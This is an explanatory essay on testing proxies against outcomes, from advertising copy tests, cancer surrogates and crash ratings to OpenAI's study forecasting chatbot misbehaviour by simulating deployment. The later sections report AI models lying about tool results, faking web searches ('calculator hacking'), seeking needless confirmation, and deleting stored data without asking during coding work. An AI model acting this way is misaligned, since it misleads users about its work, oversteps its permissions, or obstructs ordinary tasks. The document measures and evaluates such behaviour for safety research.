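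Wright (2016), in *Predicting what?*, nevertheless defended the choice of recall. Most brands' sales fluctuate constantly, and one advertisement usually has too small an effect to distinguish from random changes. Recall differs more clearly between advertisements, so Wright considered it arguably the better measure of effectiveness. He also accepted that recall ought to correlate poorly with sales, because what people buy depends partly on cues in the shop, and he called for research into those cues.

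Wright is right that sales are hard to measure. The Foundation's committee struggled to find five pairs of commercials with clear differences in sales, and it had rejected some pairs because the gap was only one or two percent. But this does not make recall a substitute for sales. Advertisers want sales, and a precise measure of something else may not tell them which commercial sells more. Noise in the sales figures does lower any proxy's correlation with sales, which makes the proxy look somewhat worse than it is.

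### What the record supports

For established brands, recall probably had a weak relation to sales, too weak to choose between two commercials with any confidence. It was more useful for new brands that people had not yet heard of. The highest correlations with sales were for persuasion, but the company that sold the test produced them. Lodish and colleagues found no strong relationship between persuasion and sales in the split-cable tests, and in the Foundation's experiment a general brand rating did well and questions about buying did poorly. An advertiser who replaced DAR with the ARS score may well have made a better choice, but had no independent proof of it.

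*Research on Advertising Research* says that every copy-testing company will have its own data showing that its measures predict sales. Findings that went against the interests of the people reporting them are therefore especially informative. Blair and Kuse found that the rival measure had some relation to sales, and Ipsos admitted that its own measure could not predict sales by itself.

The industry could have obtained much better evidence. Burke's norm drew on more than 2,500 commercials. Only one public study directly compared copy tests of new commercials for established brands with split-cable sales, and it covered five pairs of commercials. The Foundation publicly invited advertisers to contribute more in April and July of 1990, but Haley and Baldinger reported that none did.

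## How is a proxy tested against its outcome, and what counts as failing?

Validating a proxy requires cases that have both a score and a later outcome. A case is usually one product, such as a commercial, a drug or a released AI model. Testing a product on more people or prompts makes its score more precise but does not add a case.

### Measuring the match

The most common summary is correlation, which measures how closely the cases fall along a straight line when scores are plotted against outcomes. Correlation ignores units, so a test can correlate perfectly with the outcome and still misstate its size every time. If a safety test finds a behaviour in 10 percent of replies whenever the true rate is 1 percent, and in 20 percent whenever it is 2 percent, the correlation is 1 even though every figure is ten times too high.

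Calibration is how closely the size of the forecast matches the size of the outcome. A developer needs a well-calibrated test to apply a rule such as releasing a model only if its true rate is below 1 percent, but not to choose the safer of two models. Calibration can also change over time, which may be why the same ARS persuasion scores corresponded to smaller gains in market share in the 2020 figures than in the 2004 figures.

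Directional accuracy needs only the direction of each outcome, and a binomial test shows whether luck could explain it. If a test picks the better of two products in 15 pairs out of 20, the chance of doing at least that well by coin-flipping is

[C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 pairs from 20. With 14 correct the chance is nearly 0.06, which just misses the usual 5 percent standard. Even 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 51 to 91 percent.

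Beating a coin flip is sometimes too easy a standard. If a behaviour became rarer in 16 of 20 new models, someone who always predicted a fall would be right 16 times without testing anything. A proxy that was right 15 times would pass the binomial test but still be less accurate than always predicting a fall.

The usual naive forecast for the size of an outcome is "no change". In this made-up example, a developer forecasts how many times per 100,000 conversations a new model will show each of four unwanted behaviours.

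| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast for new model | New model's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | 105 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| C | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The forecasts miss the actual rates by 11.5 on average, whereas a forecast of no change would have missed by about 3. They also get the direction of change wrong for B and D. Their correlation with the actual rates is 0.97, but only because A is far more common than D, which the developer already knew.

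### How a good proxy can look bad

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them, an effect called attenuation. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.30, or about 0.27. The proxy then appears to account for 7.5 percent of the variation in outcomes instead of 25 percent. A larger sample makes it easier to show that the correlation is above zero, but does not raise it.

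A researcher who knows the reliabilities of both measures can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, but the estimate is unstable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* reports a simulation in which the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

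It also matters which error the researcher corrects for. Correcting for noise in the sales figures is fair, because that noise doesn't come from the copy test, and it raises the correlation from 0.27 to 0.39. Correcting for noise in the score as well raises it to 0.5, which a firm selling the test would presumably prefer to quote, but a manager choosing a commercial has only the noisy score.

Restricted range is a more serious problem for safety tests. If a company releases only products that pass a test, it learns the outcomes only for products with similar scores, and among those the scores may seem barely related to the outcomes. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, calculated the effect for a selection test with a true correlation of 0.50 with the outcome. The correlation falls to 0.38 among the top 70 percent of candidates,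 0.33 among the top half, and 0.23 among the top tenth.

The standard correction, as RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* page gives it, can be written as

R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among the selected products, R is the estimate for all of them, and u is the standard deviation of all the scores divided by that of the selected ones. Keeping only the top half reduces the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.60, so u is 1.66. Putting r = 0.33 into the formula gives R = 0.50, the true value.

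Selection can make the worse of two tests look better. Dunbar and Linn included a second test, with a true correlation of 0.45, that was not used directly to select candidates. Among the top half of candidates, its correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.33 for the better test, which had been used to select them. A company that compared the two tests on its released products might well drop the better one.

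*Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) describes how the American military avoided the problem during the Second World War by admitting 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their aptitude scores. When researchers looked only at the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some of the tests seemed useless, and high scorers on one of them did worse in training. Among all 1,036 men, high scores on every test predicted success. The equivalent for AI would be to release models that had failed a safety test, which is much harder to justify than admitting weak candidates to pilot training.

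Without such an experiment, nobody can check the correction's assumption that the straight-line relation among released products also holds among those held back. If models become abruptly more dangerous below a certain score, that change will not show up in data on released models.

Release decisions also tend to depend on several results at once, which makes the simple formula less accurate. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 university applicants and admitted the top 20 percent on the sum of a test score and school grades. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among applicants and 0.37 among those admitted. Test scores and grades were unrelated among applicants but correlated at −0.71 among those admitted, because a student weak on one had to be strong on the other to get in. Even after an adjustment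 for this, the simple formula's estimate was 0.10 too low on average.

Too few cases can also make a good proxy look bad. With ten cases, an observed correlation of 0.5 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from −0.19 to 0.86 (95% confidence interval). With thirty cases, the range is 0.17 to 0.73. The Advertising Research Foundation's study used five pairs of commercials.

Having too few outcomes to count can also make a valid proxy look poor in a single case. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer screening trials in which a fall in late-stage cancers was a valid proxy for a fall in deaths. The trials detected the fall in late-stage cancers 76 percent of the time but the fall in deaths only 37 percent of the time, because there were fewer deaths to count. Many trials would therefore show a clear effect on late-stage cancers but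 not on deaths. People have cited that pattern in a British trial of ovarian cancer screening as proof that late-stage cancer is a poor proxy.

### How a bad proxy can look good

A proxy and an outcome may be correlated because something else drives both. For example, companies with large safety teams might get better benchmark scores and also catch more misuse after release. Benchmark scores would then predict harm even if what the benchmark measures had no effect on harm. The prediction would hold as long as companies behaved as before, but a company that raised its score without expanding its safety team would be no safer.

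Testing many measures can also produce a false success. If a researcher compares the outcomes of ten products with 20 measures that are unrelated to those outcomes and to each other, the chance that at least one measure passes a 5 percent significance test is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. About half the time, the strongest correlation will be above 0.67 or below −0.67. A reader who sees only that measure can't tell that the researcher tried 19 others.

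A proxy can seem more accurate than it is if researchers test it on the same data they used to build it. A formula that combines k measures unrelated to the outcome, fitted to n cases, will on average account for k/(n − 1) of the variation in those cases. With five measures and ten cases, that is 56 percent, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75, yet the formula would be useless for predicting an eleventh case. The Foundation's five-question formula had this weakness. To avoid it, researchers can set some cases aside and use them only to test the final formula.

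### Why correlation is not enough

Medical researchers have studied proxies more rigorously than advertisers have. Their version is the surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or scan result that a trial uses in place of survival or symptoms. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a valid one. In simplified form, it is

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

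Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not improve the forecast of the outcome. *Informed decision‐making* sets out two further conditions: the surrogate must predict the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must be reflected in the outcome.

A made-up cancer drug shows what the criterion rules out. Suppose 90 percent of patients whose tumours disappear survive five years, compared with 60 percent of other patients, and the drug raises the share of patients whose tumours disappear from 20 to 40 percent. If the criterion holds, overall survival rises from 66 to 72 percent. But if the drug also has a side effect that lowers survival by six percentage points in both groups, to 84 and 54 percent, overall survival stays at 66 percent. The drug then doesn't improve survival, even though it makes more tumours disappear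 and patients whose tumours disappear are still more likely to survive.

Few surrogates could meet the criterion exactly, because it requires all of a treatment's effect to pass through the surrogate. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard probably unrealistic. Statisticians now often test separately whether the surrogate predicts a patient's outcome and whether a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome instead. The second test requires several randomised trials, each counting as one case.

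*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes a surrogate that passes on the first question and fails on the second. Some patients with breast cancer have drug treatment before surgery, and the surrogate is whether they have no invasive tumour left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no invasive tumour left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But treatments that cleared more tumours did not reliably prevent more relapses and deaths. A treatment's effect on the surrogate accounted for 3 percent of the variation in its effect on the outcome (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 25 percent).

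Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better proxy in another type of breast cancer treatment. In eight trials with 21,480 patients, treatment effects on disease-free survival accounted for 85 percent of the variation in effects on overall survival, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. A fifth of patients had relapsed or died after about six years, and a fifth had died after about thirteen, so using the surrogate could halve the length of a trial.

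Side effects and shared causes can both make a surrogate fail in this way, but Buyse and colleagues think a more important reason is arguably that doctors act on the surrogate result. If some of the tumour remains after surgery, they may treat the patient more aggressively, and if that works, the patient survives as long as those whose tumour was completely removed. The same problem arises when an AI developer adds filters to a model because it scored badly on a benchmark. If the filters work, the model does little harm and the bad score looks like a false alarm.

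A surrogate can also become less predictive over time. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, from a period when there were few options for later treatment, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed accounted for 98 percent of the variation in effects on survival. In a newer analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46 percent.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a much more alarming case. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the investigators first gave 2,309 patients a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. They then randomly gave the 1,727 patients for whom it did either the active drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved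 on the proxy.

After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The drugs had multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. Extra heartbeats were still a sign of danger, but a drug that suppressed them could increase the risk of death, and no amount of data on untreated patients would have revealed that. A developer who trains a model to score better on a safety benchmark makes the same kind of assumption as a doctor who prescribed these drugs, that improving the proxy will improve the outcome.

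### A proxy that passed

Crash-test ratings are a proxy for deaths on the road, and they have predicted outcomes in real crashes well. Since 2003 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has tested cars by driving a 1,500-kilogram barrier into the driver's side at 50 kilometres an hour. It rates each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on measurements from dummies and how far the side of the car is pushed in.

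In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund compared the ratings of 72 groups of car models with driver deaths from 2000 to 2009. All the cars had side airbags for the head and torso, so differences in deaths would not simply reflect which cars had airbags. The table uses a version of the rating that covers only driver protection.

| Rating | Driver deaths in left-side crashes per million registered vehicle years | Driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes |
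|---|---|---|
| Good | 4.35 | 92 |
| Acceptable | 6.81 | 136 |
| Marginal | 12.32 | 190 |
| Poor | 17.11 | 347 |

After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, Teoh and Lund estimated that a driver in a left-side crash was 70 percent less likely to die in a good-rated car than in a poor-rated one.

The evidence is strong partly because cars with poor ratings stayed on the road, so researchers could count the deaths in them. A company that releases only products that pass its tests cannot make that comparison. The two columns also show nearly the same pattern despite having different weaknesses. Reckless drivers crash more often, so the first column would exaggerate the benefit of a good rating if such drivers preferred poor-rated cars. The second column counts deaths per crash, which removes most of that bias. The result also has a plausible mechanism. When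 the researchers considered all the parts of the rating together, only the car's resistance to being pushed in clearly predicted deaths.

Like the ARS firm, the institute was checking its own test, but it took the deaths from a national census of fatal crashes instead of a private file. Its published rating, which also covers a rear passenger, matched driver deaths a little less closely. Cars rated acceptable had 135 driver deaths per 100,000 left-side crashes, more than the 126 for cars rated marginal. Good-rated cars also had a 65 percent lower death rate in rear crashes, which a side test isn't designed to predict. A shared cause, such as more careful owners, could explain this. Teoh and Lund think a stronger passenger compartment helps in most crashes, and note that the ratings match deaths less closely in other types of crash than in side crashes.

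A newer frontal test looks like a much weaker predictor of deaths. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), drivers of good-rated cars were only 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The test imitates a crash in which only the front corner of the car hits something, but federal databases do not identify such crashes, so the study had to include every frontal crash. The institute thinks the benefit is probably much larger in the crashes the test was designed for, though it could not show this.

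Almost every new car now gets a good rating on that test, so the rating cannot distinguish between them, but the underlying measurements may still do so. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests and real-world deaths* (Teoh and Arbelaez, 2022) analysed the raw results of the side test. On most measurements, at least three-quarters of the cars were within the range for a good rating, yet the measurements still predicted deaths. When the pillar between the doors moved 10 centimetres less, the driver's risk of death was 30 percent lower. A benchmark that every new model passes might likewise be more useful if its developers reported more detailed results than a pass.

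### Four verdicts

A comparison between a proxy and an outcome can end in four ways, and the verdict applies only to the use that was tested. A proxy is validated for a use when its scores forecast the outcome on new cases better than a naive forecast does, and precisely enough for the decision. Side-crash ratings meet this standard for comparing how well cars protect their drivers. There is much less evidence for adults in the back seat. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths, but it had only 172 such passengers in rated cars, all in crashes that killed someone.

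A proxy is refuted when a test that would have detected a useful relationship with the outcome finds none. CAST refuted the idea that suppressing extra heartbeats with encainide or flecainide would save lives among patients like those it enrolled. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied this result to heart conditions the trial had not covered. The disappearance of breast tumours failed to predict which treatments prevent relapse, but it is still useful for telling a patient what to expect.

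A proxy counts as "not yet tested" if nobody has compared it with the outcome, or if the comparison was too small or too noisy to be conclusive. Researchers often use such proxies anyway. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 trials, of which 17 percent used a surrogate as their main outcome. Only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

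IQWiG, the German institute that assesses new drugs, accepts a surrogate if the trials are reliable and the confidence interval for the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the outcome lies entirely above 0.85, according to Lux, Böhme and colleagues (2019) in *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*. If the interval lies entirely below 0.7, the correlation is too low to support the surrogate. IQWiG treats any other result as unclear. The cut-offs are arbitrary, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* points out, but using the whole interval prevents a small study from counting as a refutation.

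Lux and colleagues applied the rule to the time before advanced breast cancer progresses. In 16 trials with 5,324 patients, the correlation between treatment effects on this time and effects on survival was 0.72, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.90, so the result was "unclear". They calculated that a large enough effect on progression would still imply longer survival. Only one of the 16 trials had an effect that large, and it found no statistically significant gain in survival.

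The remaining verdict, "not testable by this route", applies when the outcome is too rare to count, when nobody records it, or when every product on the market passed the test by the same margin. Collecting more of the same data would not help, and the proxy may be excellent or worthless. If a developer tests whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a year without an attack is almost no evidence that the test works, because there would very probably have been no attack anyway.

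## Do safety test scores predict how often a released model misbehaves?

Some bad behaviour by chatbots is common enough to count, so a developer can compare a model's test results before release with what it did afterwards. The most direct comparison of this kind comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked a conventional benchmark, called Challenging Prompts, and their own method, called deployment simulation, against real ChatGPT conversations. Deployment simulation takes real past conversations and has an unreleased model write a new last reply to each.

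The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before answering. The outcome measure was the production rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs in a released model's real traffic.

### How deployment simulation works

Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2 and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations and delete everything after each one. GPT-5.4 then writes the next reply.

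An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Graders then count the known kinds, and the share of replies they flag is the forecast. The researchers fix the graders' instructions at this point. After the release, they run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the two rates. In the paper's notation, the forecast for a behaviour c is

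r_c(5.4 → 5.2)

which is the rate of c when GPT-5.4 completes conversations that began with GPT-5.2. The researchers hope it will be close to r_c(5.4), the rate after release.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation, so the method can't show how users would have responded to that reply. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

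They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of content that OpenAI does not allow, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned honesty. "Lying about tools" means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result. "Calculator hacking", which first appeared in GPT-5.1, means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

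Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded only the last reply in each conversation. For behaviours that involve deception, it also read the tested model's private reasoning, because a false statement is easier to identify as a lie if that reasoning contradicts it.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Within those limits, the sample was random, like Burke's samples of television viewers.

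### The conventional benchmark

OpenAI built the Challenging Prompts test set from real conversations in which its earlier models had misbehaved. It tests each new model on the set and publishes the share of acceptable replies in a system card, the safety report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company introduced the set because models had begun to score near the maximum on its older tests.

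The same document warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic. But OpenAI uses the results in launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The results can predict how a model will behave in ordinary use only if models that do worse on the prompts usually also do worse with the public.

Williams and colleagues considered Challenging Prompts a strong alternative to their method because its prompts came from real users. Challenging Prompts covers nine of the 20 behaviours, all of them types of disallowed content.

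### Which way the rates moved

The four models give three comparisons between a new model and its predecessor, each covering nine behaviours. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 20 of the 27 changes, and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 16. Many of these changes were tiny. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the rate of unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000, and predicting the direction of that change correctly would have been luck.

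Williams and colleagues therefore focused on the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the table, each arrow points from the old model to the new one, and rates are per 100,000 replies.

| New model | Behaviour | Production rate | Simulated rate | Challenging Prompts failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% (tie) |
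| GPT-5.1 | Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | 3.0 → 4.6 | 0.9% → 8.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7% → 15.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 27.5 → 38.6 | 24.1% → 29.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8% → 4.1% (wrong) |
| GPT-5.2 | Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% (tie) |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9% → 2.1% |
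| GPT-5.2 | Non-violent wrongdoing | 23.6 → 13.2 | 30.4 → 22.3 | 16.3% → 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 (wrong) | 6.6% → 3.9% (wrong) |
| GPT-5.4 | Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% (tie) |
| GPT-5.4 | Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 → 12.3 | 7.3 → 7.9 | 0.9% → 3.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% (wrong) |

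Simulation was right in 12 of the 13 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Always predicting a rise would have been right in 8. Flipping a coin would get at least 12 right about one time in 600, and at least 7 right half the time.

When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing (helping with violent harm or related crimes) rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on Challenging Prompts but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 in real use. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have wrongly expected more of these replies after the release. Both results could be accurate, because GPT-5.1 may have handled the hardest requests worse than GPT-5 did and the much more numerous ordinary ones better.

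The gap between 12 and 7 makes the benchmark look worse than it was. Three of its six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. The extremism set is probably small, since later models' scores of 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 would fit four, two and one failures out of 53 prompts. A set of that size can easily miss a change in a rare behaviour.

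Simulation's three successes on extremism are also weak evidence. If each simulation covered about 200,000 replies, a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 is one or two flagged replies, and 1.3 is two or three. One more or one fewer flagged reply could have reversed the forecast.

Excluding extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. Their results differed in only two cases, both about violent wrongdoing, and simulation was right in both. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

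The errors in Challenging Prompts follow a pattern, though. Its failure rate rose for all eight behaviours other than extremism with GPT-5.1, and fell for all eight with GPT-5.2. In real use, four of the eight became more common and four less common with GPT-5.1, and three became more common and five less common with GPT-5.2. The benchmark may mainly reflect a model's general caution and miss changes in particular behaviours. Simulation had the same problem with GPT-5.2, predicting a fall in every behaviour.

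Nine of the 13 cases were also retrospective, since the production data already existed when the researchers made the forecasts. Only for the other four, all about GPT-5.4, had the researchers not seen the outcomes. Simulation predicted all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two.

Challenging Prompts predicted the direction correctly in 7 of 13 cases. That is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 25 to 81 percent, which is too wide a range to establish whether the method can predict direction. The range for simulation is 64 to nearly 100 percent. Both ranges are probably too narrow because the cases are not independent, since one change in a model's training can affect several behaviours at once.

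### Forecasting the rate itself

Simulation also produces a forecast of how common each behaviour will be. Williams and colleagues compared forecast and actual rates for 60 combinations of behaviour and model and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation exists only because some behaviours are always much more common than others.

On the same scale, GPT-5.4's actual rates across the 20 behaviours correlate at 0.88 with the simulated rates and at 0.87 with the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2. The typical error was also about the same, a factor of 1.5, whether the forecast came from simulation or from assuming that the rates would stay at GPT-5.2's level.

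Their largest errors were on different behaviours. The figures below, from Williams and colleagues, are per 100,000 replies and include one of the closest simulated forecasts and the worst.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 production rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Seeking needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
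| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and simulation produced an impressive forecast, within 5 percent of the new rate. A developer with that forecast could have investigated the problem before release, whereas a forecast of no change can never give a warning. But simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, and it became three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledged that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

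Their main hypothesis was that simulation would forecast rates better than the assumption of no change. To test it, they scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual count:

loss = −[K ln(p) + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies examined and K is the number the grader flagged. The loss is lowest when p equals the actual rate. Simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average loss was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so the study did not support the hypothesis.

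That average depends on a few common behaviours, because the same proportional error adds more to the loss when a behaviour is common than when it is rare. Compared with assuming no change, simulation did worse on fabricated facts by slightly more than it did better on lying about tools, and it also did worse on calculator hacking. Without fabricated facts, simulation would have had the lower average loss. The result therefore doesn't show that simulation is better than assuming no change, and it is only weak evidence that simulation is no better.

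Simulation beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasised the first result, arguing that large changes matter most to a launch decision. However, the 11 behaviours were selected because their rates changed that much, so the no-change forecast was certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on each. A developer also cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much.

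### What happened to the preregistered test

Williams and colleagues preregistered the GPT-5.4 study by publicly recording their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules before seeing the results. This prevents researchers from later choosing whichever analysis makes their method look best.

OpenAI's team filed the first version of its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but they made some of them after the model was public.

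The second hypothesis was that simulation would forecast production rates better than the Challenging Prompts benchmark. The benchmark gives failure percentages on hard prompts, so the researchers had to convert these into production rates. For each of the nine behaviours, they fitted a line to the three earlier models' benchmark scores and production rates, on logarithmic scales, and used it to predict a rate for GPT-5.4.

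Forecasts from a line through only three points are fragile, so they are fairly easy to beat. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a predicted rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4. The previous model's rate, 13.3, would have been a much better guess.

If the two methods were equally good, each behaviour would be as likely to favour one as the other. For nine behaviours, there are 512 possible combinations of which method each one favours. The p-value is the share of these in which simulation does at least as well as it actually did. With the April forecasts, this was 3 out of 512, or 0.006.

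After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts rates. Correcting it improved the benchmark's forecasts and raised the p-value to 24 out of 512, or 0.047. They also found a copying error that gave one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. This error had favoured simulation over a forecast of no change, and correcting it raised the p-value for that comparison from 0.20 to 0.66.

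Williams and colleagues were right to make the corrections, and they reported the results at every stage. But a p-value of 0.047 that depends on changes made after the outcomes were known is much weaker evidence than 0.006 from a fixed plan. They write that the final figure "should not be described as confirmatory". With the original March forecasts, the p-value was 0.13.

### Why the forecasts missed

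A simulated rate can be wrong for two main reasons. Users may send the new model different requests from those they sent the old one, or the simulation may not reproduce the conditions in which the released model runs. Williams and colleagues separated the two by having GPT-5.4 complete its own real conversations again. Because the requests were the same, any remaining difference between the simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation or from chance.

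The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With perfectly realistic conditions, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspected that the main cause was their software for generating replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since changed the software they use. Tools are harder to simulate, because a web search returns different results a month later and a model that edits files needs those files in their original state.

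Production rates are also unstable. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's release than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may be due to OpenAI changing ChatGPT's instructions, which it does without releasing a new model. A single production rate for GPT-5.2 averages over these changes, and even a perfect test could not have predicted the rate in every week.

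The next release did not provide a second test of the method. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the simulation had changed too much since the GPT-5.5 forecasts for anyone to check them fairly. OpenAI had forecast about 56 replies containing harassment per 100,000 for GPT-5.5, and it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. But when it simulated both models with the new system, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so most of the drop probably came from changes in the measurement.

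OpenAI checked how realistic the new simulation was by regenerating GPT-5.5's replies in GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for the other behaviours. These figures exclude error from changes in what users ask, so they don't measure how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour.

The GPT-5.6 card also describes one forecast that seems to have come true. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed increases of similar size. However, some of the simulated conversations had started with an earlier version of the same model, which made this forecast easier than one based entirely on a predecessor's traffic.

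Besides forecasting rates, the method is meant to find new problems. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that it would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. They considered this limited evidence because it concerned one fairly common behaviour they already knew about. GPT-5.4's real traffic contained no new type of misbehaviour that the audit could find. If the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times, it should have caught any that occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies.

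### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can run this method on ChatGPT traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both worked on the original study, tested whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts.

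Researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 behaviours, and the researchers compared the rates with those in ChatGPT traffic. The correlation was 0.65, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a production rate anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

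Ranking the models on a single behaviour is a better test of WildChat. Across 18 behaviours, the average rank correlation between WildChat and production was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Williams and colleagues used WildChat in a similar comparison of three models and identified the better of two models 63.9 percent of the time. Both results are better than chance, but a developer or regulator using WildChat would still often pick the wrong model.

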